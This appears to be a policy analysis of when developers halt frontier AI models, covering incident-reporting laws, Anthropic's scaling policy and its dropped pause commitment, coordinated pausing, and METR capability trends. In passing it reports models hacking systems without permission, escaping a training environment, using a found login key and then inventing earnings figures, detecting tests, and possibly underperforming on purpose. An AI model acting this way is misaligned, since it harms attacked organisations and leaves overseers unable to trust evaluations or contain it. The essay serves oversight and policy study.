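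In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari and colleagues try to improve the reports without waiting for new laws. They set out a single format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU, and suggest that developers can generally keep the work manageable by concentrating on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. In July, however, two of OpenAI's internal models attacked computer systems without permission. A report on only one of them would not have shown a regulator everything a halt needed to cover.

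Employees can sometimes warn a regulator before a harm-based trigger is met, because their reports don't require an incident. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger. The OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring months before the breach might have qualified for this protection, depending on their jobs and on how specific the danger was. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

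### OpenAI's voluntary targets

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced deadlines of its own for publishing cases in which its models misbehave. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks:

- OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
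- It allows 12 business days for a case that needs a minor investigation.
- Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. OpenAI expects these to be mainly complex cases involving third parties.

The targets reach much further than the state laws in one respect, because they cover cases that involve no injury or damage. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six incidents OpenAI published with the announcement involved unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model used an exposed login key it had found online, then invented earnings figures when it still couldn't find the real ones. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, about 11 months before publication.

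OpenAI's policy is to favour disclosure even when it is unsure how significant an incident is. Employees whose concerns are overruled can appeal to senior leaders, and the company can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. But it may delay releasing details for legal or security reasons, and no regulator can fine it for missing its own target.

The exception for third parties is a serious limitation, since attacks on other organisations are the events most likely to justify a halt. The Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents would probably both have gone to the slowest track. If the shorter targets had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have published it by 20 or 28 August. The public did not learn of it until 23 September, a week after OpenAI announced the targets. That announcement covered six incidents but did not include the Medicare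 breach, which OpenAI had by then known about for at least five weeks.

Delaying public disclosure of a weakness can give the victim time to repair its systems, but that doesn't explain a delay in telling the victim. A separate, shorter deadline for private notice would let the victim learn of the weakness before the public does.

OpenAI was quicker to disclose the event of 20 September, when an agent reached a public chatbot. It did so by the fifth business day, within the shorter target. Like the legal deadlines, the targets can help only after somebody has noticed and flagged a case.

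### Enforcement and official reports

The public will learn little from developers' reports. Californians cannot obtain them through public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to lawmakers and the governor may have trade secrets removed.

California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual incident report by 1 January 2027. The state's page for the report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as of August 2026. New York's first report is due in January 2028. Both reports will combine and anonymise incidents, so readers probably will not be able to tell which model caused harm or whether its developer already had a successor to it.

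The EU's incident-reporting rules are also new. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents (MLex, 2025), but it could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach.

Several American states have relied on lawsuits and demands for documents instead. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its records after the breach, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena some weeks later. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general spoke of a "loss of control". SB 53 uses the same phrase, but a developer must report an incident on that ground only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

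## Capability thresholds with a safety margin

A developer can halt before a model causes an injury or a billion dollars of damage, by testing what the model can do and stopping when the result reaches a level fixed in advance. The developer can run the test before release or partway through training, so the halt can apply to its newest model. But tests come at intervals, and a model may pass a dangerous level between two of them. To prevent this, the developer can leave a safety margin by setting the trigger below the capability level it considers dangerous.

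### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) included such a margin in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks that took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Anthropic committed to pausing training before a model became too capable for the safeguards in place.

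Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same capability without improvements in training methods. Raw computing power understates progress because it leaves out those improvements. If a company doubles its computing power, and its new methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold.

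Anthropic promised to test for level 3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It also promised to test every three months, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model more capable without new pretraining. It aimed to set the trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. Because this sixfold margin is larger than the fourfold increase between tests, a model that narrowly missed the trigger in one test would reach the next test before it became dangerous.

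Suppose, with invented numbers, that level 3 begins at 600 units of effective compute, which puts the trigger at 100. In the worst case, staff test a model at 99 units and find nothing. The next test is due at 396 units, when the model sets off the trigger but is still about a third short of level 3. If the trigger were at 600, a model tested at 599 units could reach 2,396 before the next test, almost four times the compute at which level 3 begins.

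The margin between 396 and 600 gives staff time to run the tests while training continues. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, and the increase from 99 to 396 took 60 days, they have 41 days before the model reaches 600. A slower evaluation or a sudden improvement in training methods would use up the margin.

If a model set off the trigger and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the result. It could resume training with new tests if the old ones had been too cautious. If the model was close to level 3, it would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed level 3, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

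A model already on sale might also prove more capable than its tests had shown. Anthropic would then stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, but it expected the safety margin would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

### How the margin disappeared

Anthropic removed the sixfold margin in October 2024, after about 13 months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit from three months to six. A model needed a full assessment when it reached either limit, and Anthropic aimed to complete it within about a month. For a model just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could allow an increase of less than fourfold before safeguards were ready.

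Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its change log that nobody could yet confidently predict how large a margin was needed. Testing every three months had also left teams too little time to improve their methods.

Anthropic (2026) lists where the company fell short in the policy's first year. Its most recent tests finished three days late, which hardly matters. Two other shortfalls are more serious. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capability was still rising smoothly. But the calculation above works only if the developer knows how far the model is from a dangerous level of capability, and in that domain Anthropic was relying on rough predictions.

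The 2024 policy instead required Anthropic to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced level 3 safeguards, a step it describes as a precaution for when a model has clearly approached a threshold but may not have passed it.

This version could also have halted work on a successor. If a model needed level 3 security that Anthropic could not provide, the company would pause the pretraining of any other model that was at least as capable. Because the pause depended on capability, giving a successor a different name would not have exempted it.

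### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. It no longer included the commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

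The company also found thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Anthropic (2026) gives biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies with people could provide better evidence, but they took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Measuring capability can therefore have the same problem as waiting for harm, because the result may describe an older model.

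Anthropic added that governments had acted slowly, and that it might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels on its own. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it would still delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead and no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a company is under the most pressure to neglect safety. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it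 thought it should.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have shown other companies and governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report admitting a high risk while defending the model's release would not provoke the same reaction. They also worry that companies with similar policies will weaken them.

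Williams and Freund are nevertheless fairly positive overall, because they would rather have an honest statement of what Anthropic will do than a promise it is likely to break. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and since 2024 its policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The commitment to pause also gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since that could be very expensive.

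In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is harsher and sees Anthropic as "basically giving up on hard commitments". He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Anthropic's point about competition is a good reason to want a rule that binds every developer. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, so they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

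### Coordinated pausing

Researchers had proposed a way for developers to stop together eleven days after Anthropic's first policy took effect. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggest a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model proves sufficiently dangerous, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
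3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards, with outside help if needed.
5. Developers resume only after reaching a safety threshold.

The pause would stop training and fine-tuning, including scheduled runs that had not begun. It would also stop the release of similar models and restrict access to those already on sale. Developers would hold back related research so that others could not quickly build the same thing. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming could be higher than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

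They describe four ways to organise the scheme:

| Version | Why developers would pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | Contracts with one auditor, which tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The law | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor particularly promising because it would be useful and fairly realistic. Competitors that agree with each other to stop work might break antitrust law, and using a third party could help them avoid this. But companies may not want to give one auditor the power to cost them billions of dollars. Using several auditors would spread that power, though a company that had fallen behind might then welcome a pause as a chance to catch up.

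As written, this scheme covers more than any halt that OpenAI or Anthropic ordered in 2026, since it applies to the successor, the next scheduled run and competitors' models. In practice, its coverage would depend on which models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett leave that open, so a developer could argue that its successor was too different to be covered. They also leave open what level of danger should start a pause. The scheme cannot restrict access to a model whose weights are already public.

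### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, sets capability levels and the safeguards each requires. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above "High", for hacking. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The two-week pause in some training that month was a response to the Hugging Face breach.

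OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement. Two days later it began releasing Astra with restrictions, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The threshold therefore affected OpenAI's newest flagship model before any customer could use it.

But OpenAI had no margin left. By the time it acted, Astra may already have reached the level the company considered critical. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, such a model would have passed both the trigger and the whole safety margin beyond it. OpenAI could still control who used Astra and where, but it was too late to decide whether to create a model with those abilities. Acting on an uncertain result did help. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, work that fell short of its new security requirements might have continued for another 25 days.

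The confirmed rating also did not stop the release. A threshold in these frameworks usually sets the safeguards a model needs, so a company can carry on once it believes they are in place. For Astra, the restrictions are therefore as important as the rating. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that a temporary pause by one company was not enough and that governments should stop the creation of such systems.

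Other developers did not follow. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, OpenAI's result could have led its competitors to pause similar models. A week later, according to Axios, Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. That may have been correct, but Anthropic made the assessment itself, using its own rules.

### Stopping before training starts

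A capability test requires a model to test, so it can stop a training run partway through at the earliest. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under such a rule, the developer would have to justify starting the run, and a regulator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

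A developer cannot test a model before training it. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for forecasting each model's capabilities before training, but the company did not treat the forecasts as firm commitments. A year later it gave up its sixfold margin because it could not make precise predictions. A safety case for a new run would therefore have to depend heavily on the developer's plans to contain, monitor and protect the model. The developer can check those arrangements in advance, but it may miss a flaw. In September, OpenAI mistakenly believed that its training environment had no route to the live internet.

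Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 stock market filing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of its next frontier model would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The October filing described a delay that had already happened, so this one was probably separate. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

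The same day, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Delaying the next training run limits how far the gap between the company's public and internal models can widen during that pause, although Anthropic can still improve the models it has.

These delays required neither harm nor a dangerous test result, and they affected a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain. They also came after the company had dropped its commitment to pause, so a delay doesn't require such a commitment. But no published threshold determines when the delay must end, and the company has strong reasons to keep it short. In its filing, it warned investors that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei described six weeks as substantial in an industry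 where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

He also called for a law requiring developers to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives an outside authority that power over successor models.

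### Missed abilities and moving thresholds

Thresholds depend on tests, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that no test could establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. A model may do much better with clearer instructions, better tools or more computing power. Mythos Preview did much better with more computing power in the AI Security Institute's tests.

A margin can absorb some of this error, as can a rule that treats an uncertain result as a crossing, but both produce more false alarms. Uncertain results are also becoming more common. One of Anthropic's thresholds is crossed if a model can fully do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. If every new model produces an uncertain result,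 a company must either pause so often that it hardly trains anything or never pause, which would leave it without a working threshold.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as newer ones did in Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 attack. In its 2023 policy, the company raised the possibility that a future model could hide its abilities, and in the 2026 version it warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

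A model that recognises when it is being tested poses a bigger problem for measuring behaviour than for measuring ability. It can simply behave well during the test, whereas to stay below a capability threshold it would have to fail on purpose at tasks it could do. Anthropic's 2024 policy required tests on versions of a model without safety training, and with some fine-tuning to bring out their skills. This should reveal abilities that a model normally refuses to use, but it may not work on one that deliberately underperforms. Monitoring real internal work provides a further check, because a model has to use its abilities there to be useful, but this is only possible once staff are already using the model.

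A developer can get around a threshold most easily by changing it. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for self-replication into a checkpoint that led only to more tests and preparation. In May 2025, the month it introduced level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, 11 days after announcing that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level.

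Some of these changes were probably sensible. Anthropic concluded that the abilities it had described in 2023 did not need level 3 protection, and that its level 3 security did not need to stop insiders because they were not the main danger. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of its scenarios were still theoretical, and a new version could be stricter. Williams and Freund also expect safety frameworks to need revision as models change. But a company whose newest model has just reached a threshold is a poor judge of whether the threshold was wrong. An outside body could review the change first, and the old rule could stay in force until then.

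## How long the lags were and how much capability grew

To choose a safety margin, a developer or regulator has to estimate how long a halt takes to begin and how much models improve in the meantime. The cases from 2023 to 2026 give some idea of the delay.

In the table, disclosure means telling the public. The last column names the newest model the same developer is now known to have had when it halted something, or when it learned of the harm if it halted nothing. Outsiders often did not know about that model at the time.

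| Case | Release | Harm | Detection | Disclosure | Halt or nearest equivalent | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot (GPT-4) | 7 February 2023 | February 2023, possibly November 2022 | by 17 February 2023 | February 2023 | limits on use, 17 February 2023 | GPT-4 |
| GPT-4o, sycophantic update | 24–25 April 2025 | from 24 April | 27 April | visible to users at once | reversal began 28 April | o3 |
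| GPT-4o, users in crisis | 13 May 2024 | by April 2025 (alleged) | by early August 2025 | by July 2025, through journalists | none; retired from ChatGPT 13 February 2026 | GPT-5 and an unreleased mathematics model |
| Espionage through Claude Code | version unknown | first half of September 2025 | about 15 September | 13 November | none; accounts banned | Sonnet 4.5, unreleased |
| Early Opus 4.6, in a test | 5 February 2026 | January 2026 | August | 9 September | none for this breach | Model 2, unreleased |
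| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model, in tests | 16 April 2026; June; unreleased | from April | 23–24 July | 30 July | cybersecurity tests stopped, 23 July | Model 2, unreleased |
| Gemini, in a test | version unknown | May 2026 | late July | 18 September | unknown | unknown |
| Medicare portal | unreleased | 18 June 2026 | by 12 August | 23 September | none for this breach | Astra, unreleased |
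| Hugging Face | never released | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | tests from 19 July, model by 25 July | Astra, in training |
| Escape during training | unreleased | none known | 20 September 2026 | by 25 September | one run on 20 September, wider pause by 25 September | GPT-6.1 Astra, unreleased |

The exact release dates of GPT-4o, o3 and Opus 4.7 come from Epoch AI. The table leaves out Meta's breach and OpenAI's breach of a real website because neither company has said when the harm occurred.

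### Which stage took longest

The longest stage for Bing's chatbot was the 160–190 days between the end of training and the preview. For GPT-4o and users in crisis, it was the eleven months from release to Adam Raine's death, although his parents allege that the harm began months earlier. In the espionage case, it was the 59 days between detection and publication.

Detection took longest in Anthropic's two sets of test breaches and in Google's. The Medicare case is unclear because OpenAI has not said exactly when it found the breach. If OpenAI found it before 6 August, telling the public took longer than detection.

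The remaining cases moved faster. OpenAI took about three days to notice the sycophantic update. The longest stage in the Hugging Face case was the 30 days between the reported start of the research model's training and the breach, and in the September case it was the up to five days between stopping one run and pausing the others.

Recognizing the harm took days when the fault was obvious to users or when a capable victim was monitoring its own systems. It took roughly two to eight months when the main evidence was in a developer's test records. The case of GPT-4o users in crisis does not fit this pattern, because the cause of the harm was hard to establish.

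The total lag can be estimated for only two of the harmful cases. It was 170–200 days for Bing, if Microsoft's limits count as a halt, and 0–44 days for Hugging Face. In the other cases, either the developer has not said when training ended or nobody halted the model that caused the harm.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

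p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended. Models usually finish faster than people do. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee rather than by someone who knows the project.

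In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers nearly eleven months of progress, longer than most of the lags in the table.

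On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

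Estimates of how fast the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles vary by period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though it corrected a mistake in its method that March. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months.

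The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

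Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Difficulty rises more regularly with task length above 30 minutes, so this matters more for the older part of the trend than for current models.

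### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, which lets readers compare models from different years even when newer models score near the maximum on individual tests. Epoch AI describes a score on its own as abstract. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (released August 2025) scores 150.

In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis puts the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and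 GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. When Epoch AI tried both models on its own work, neither met its standard for an employee.

A single score can omit differences between skills that matter to a regulator. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A regulator worried about hacking would probably care more about the software engineering score.

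The index allows a rough measure of the successor gap, though only between released models:

- When Adam Raine's parents sued, GPT-5 was 21 points above the original GPT-4o.
- When Anthropic published its espionage report, Sonnet 4.5 was 2.5 points above Opus 4.1. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the real difference could be close to nothing.
- When Anthropic disclosed its first test breaches in July 2026, Fable 5 was 6.5 points above Opus 4.7.
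- When Anthropic found the January breach, Fable 5 was 7.5 points above Opus 4.6.

The gaps in 2026 were probably larger, because the index has no scores for the unreleased models that Anthropic was already using.

Epoch AI reports that no model since GPT-4 has led the index for much more than three months. If a halt comes six months after a leading model's release, a better model is therefore likely to be on the market already, though perhaps from another company.

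### Growth during a lag

If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^(L/D)

The index rises by a fixed number of points instead, so its growth is the yearly rate multiplied by the lag in years.

| Lag | Horizon, doubling every 89 days | Horizon, doubling every 4 months | Horizon, doubling every 7 months | Index, at 15 points a year |
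|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | × 1.6 | × 1.4 | × 1.2 | + 2.5 |
| 6 months | × 4.1 | × 2.8 | × 1.8 | + 7.5 |
| 12 months | × 17 | × 8 | × 3.3 | + 15 |

At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown about 1.5-fold between the first confirmed espionage attacks and Anthropic's report, and 2.8-fold to fourfold in the six to eight months Anthropic took to discover the January breach. It would have grown more than 13-fold in the fifteen months between GPT-4o's release and the Raines' lawsuit. The choice of doubling time makes little difference for short lags but changes the result by a factor of five over a year.

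With a safety margin based on the same formula, the trigger is:

trigger = danger level / 2^(L/D)

*L* must now cover the full time from when a model reaches the trigger to when the halt takes effect, including any wait for the next test. Anthropic's 2023 margin rested on similar reasoning but was measured in computing power.

As an illustration, suppose that models became dangerous once they could do 160-hour tasks, or about four weeks of full-time work. Nobody has shown that this is the right danger level for anything. With a six-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the task horizon would grow about 2.8-fold during the lag, so the trigger would be 160 / 2.8, or about 57 hours. It would be about 39 hours if the horizon doubled every 89 days, and about 88 hours if it doubled every seven months.

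Measurement error could remove most of this margin. If METR's method understated horizons by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers, a model measured at 57 hours would have a true horizon of about 130 hours. Horizons would then reach 160 hours in about five weeks rather than six months.

The uncertainty about current models is just as large. If models were at 16 hours when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that figure doubled every four months, they would reach 57 hours in mid-November. Starting instead from the ends of the model's confidence interval, they could reach it as early as April 2026 or as late as March 2027. A regulator using this trigger could not have been confident about whether models had already reached it.

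### What the calculation leaves out

A time horizon does not measure harm. GPT-4o's failures with people in crisis had little to do with how long a software task it could complete, and its more capable successor was probably safer for them. Growth in the horizon is more relevant to hacking, where an attack is more dangerous if the model can carry out many steps in sequence.

METR's trend may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI show much slower growth. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle with 80 per cent reliability grew far less than METR's trend would suggest. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts about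 automated research, but it is less reassuring about attacks on computer systems, because an attacker can often check immediately whether a step has worked.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but companies advance in steps. Even a seven-month doubling time would have predicted that the horizon would at least double in the seven to eight months after GPT-4 finished training, but OpenAI had apparently not begun training GPT-5 by then. In September 2024, by contrast, capability jumped. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models begins almost five points above its trend for earlier models, which is about four months' progress at the current rate. A margin based on average growth would have been too small for any lag that included that jump.

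The newest internal model is also often unknown, so the trend among public models may be the wrong one to use. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and reported in November that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes all three as better than any model the public has seen. Anthropic could therefore have finished training one or two new models during a lag of only two months.

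The acceleration is hard to see without those models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. If growth in time horizons sped up by a similar amount, doubling them every two months instead of every four, they would grow eightfold in six months rather than 2.8-fold, and the illustrative trigger would fall from 57 hours to 20.

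But METR's result is uncertain. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

### Why published incidents are a biased sample

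The lags in the first table all come from incidents that somebody found and made public. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that incident databases rely heavily on the news, which favours novel, emotional stories with clear victims over technical failures. Even a complete list would be hard to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a rising count can mean that AI causes harm more often per use, that more people use it, or that more of the harm gets reported.

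*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading such counts can be. The researchers borrowed methods from epidemiologists, who have long worked with late and incomplete reports of disease. Where they had the data, they corrected incident counts for reporting delays, usage and media attention. They then sorted each month into one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare incidents under control.

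For self-driving cars, they could check the result against official records. The AI Incident Database held 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with 565 reports that came an average of 170 days after the event. California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision within ten days. In the period from 2019 that both sources covered, the database recorded at most four incidents a month and none in 54 per cent of months. The state recorded at least one collision every month and as many as 22.

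The correlation between the two records was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their phases agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Shifting one record by up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match, so late reporting was not the main reason for the mismatch. The database largely reflected which events journalists had covered.

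Some of the mismatch probably arises because the database included incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the state's records of autonomous testing would not cover. The study also counts 85 overlapping months, although the dates it gives span only 74. But these problems are unlikely to explain why one record showed no incidents in more than half the months while the other showed incidents in every month.

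Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Half of those since 2021 were reported within about a day, so no single correction for delay would suit both kinds of harm. The raw count surged in 2023, but after the researchers adjusted for Google searches about deepfakes and for the availability of the software, the count showed a lasting increase from March 2022. They had no official record to check this against, and they estimated availability from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked the main programs, which is a crude measure of how much the programs were used. Still, someone relying on the raw count could have noticed the increase about a year late.

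The ten cases in the first table are also a biased sample. An incident from July 2026, for example, could be included only if somebody found it within about five months, which makes the typical detection lag look shorter than it is. The cases are not independent, since several happened in Irregular's tests and several came to light only because of the Hugging Face breach. Nine of the ten involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which may be because those companies had more incidents than their competitors or because they looked harder and published more.

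## Which triggers and halts could reach the newest model

Governments and developers can decide in advance what triggers a halt and what it covers, although nobody ordering a halt can control how fast models improve. Each choice results in some false alarms or lost work.

### Harm, near misses and internal warnings

Confirmed harm can trigger a halt, but so can a near miss or an internal warning, such as an alert that a model has got past a barrier. In the Hugging Face case, the first warning came about 46 days before the breach and a near miss came 14 days before it. OpenAI traced the harm to its agents nine days after the breach began. An earlier trigger saves time mainly by removing the wait for harm, but it produces more false alarms because most warnings don't lead to harm.

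In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined what is missed under rules that are triggered only by harm. They drew on rules from public health, finance and other fields to write eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, checking what evidence was available at each point. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the decision would change.

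Five incidents qualified for escalation, the highest of three outcomes, including the espionage campaign through Claude Code and psychological harm to chatbot users. Two led to a lesser alert, including one in which a platform for AI agents left exposed a database containing about 1.5 million access tokens. The other three were discarded under the criteria, including an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI's role was unconfirmed.

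Gomez and colleagues find four faults in current rules, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act:

- Most require confirmed harm, even for dangers that a developer can see earlier. A developer may notice that somebody has stolen a model's weights but have no view of what the thief does with them.
- They assess each incident separately. Users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak, which looks like a moderate harm if an official considers one image at a time.
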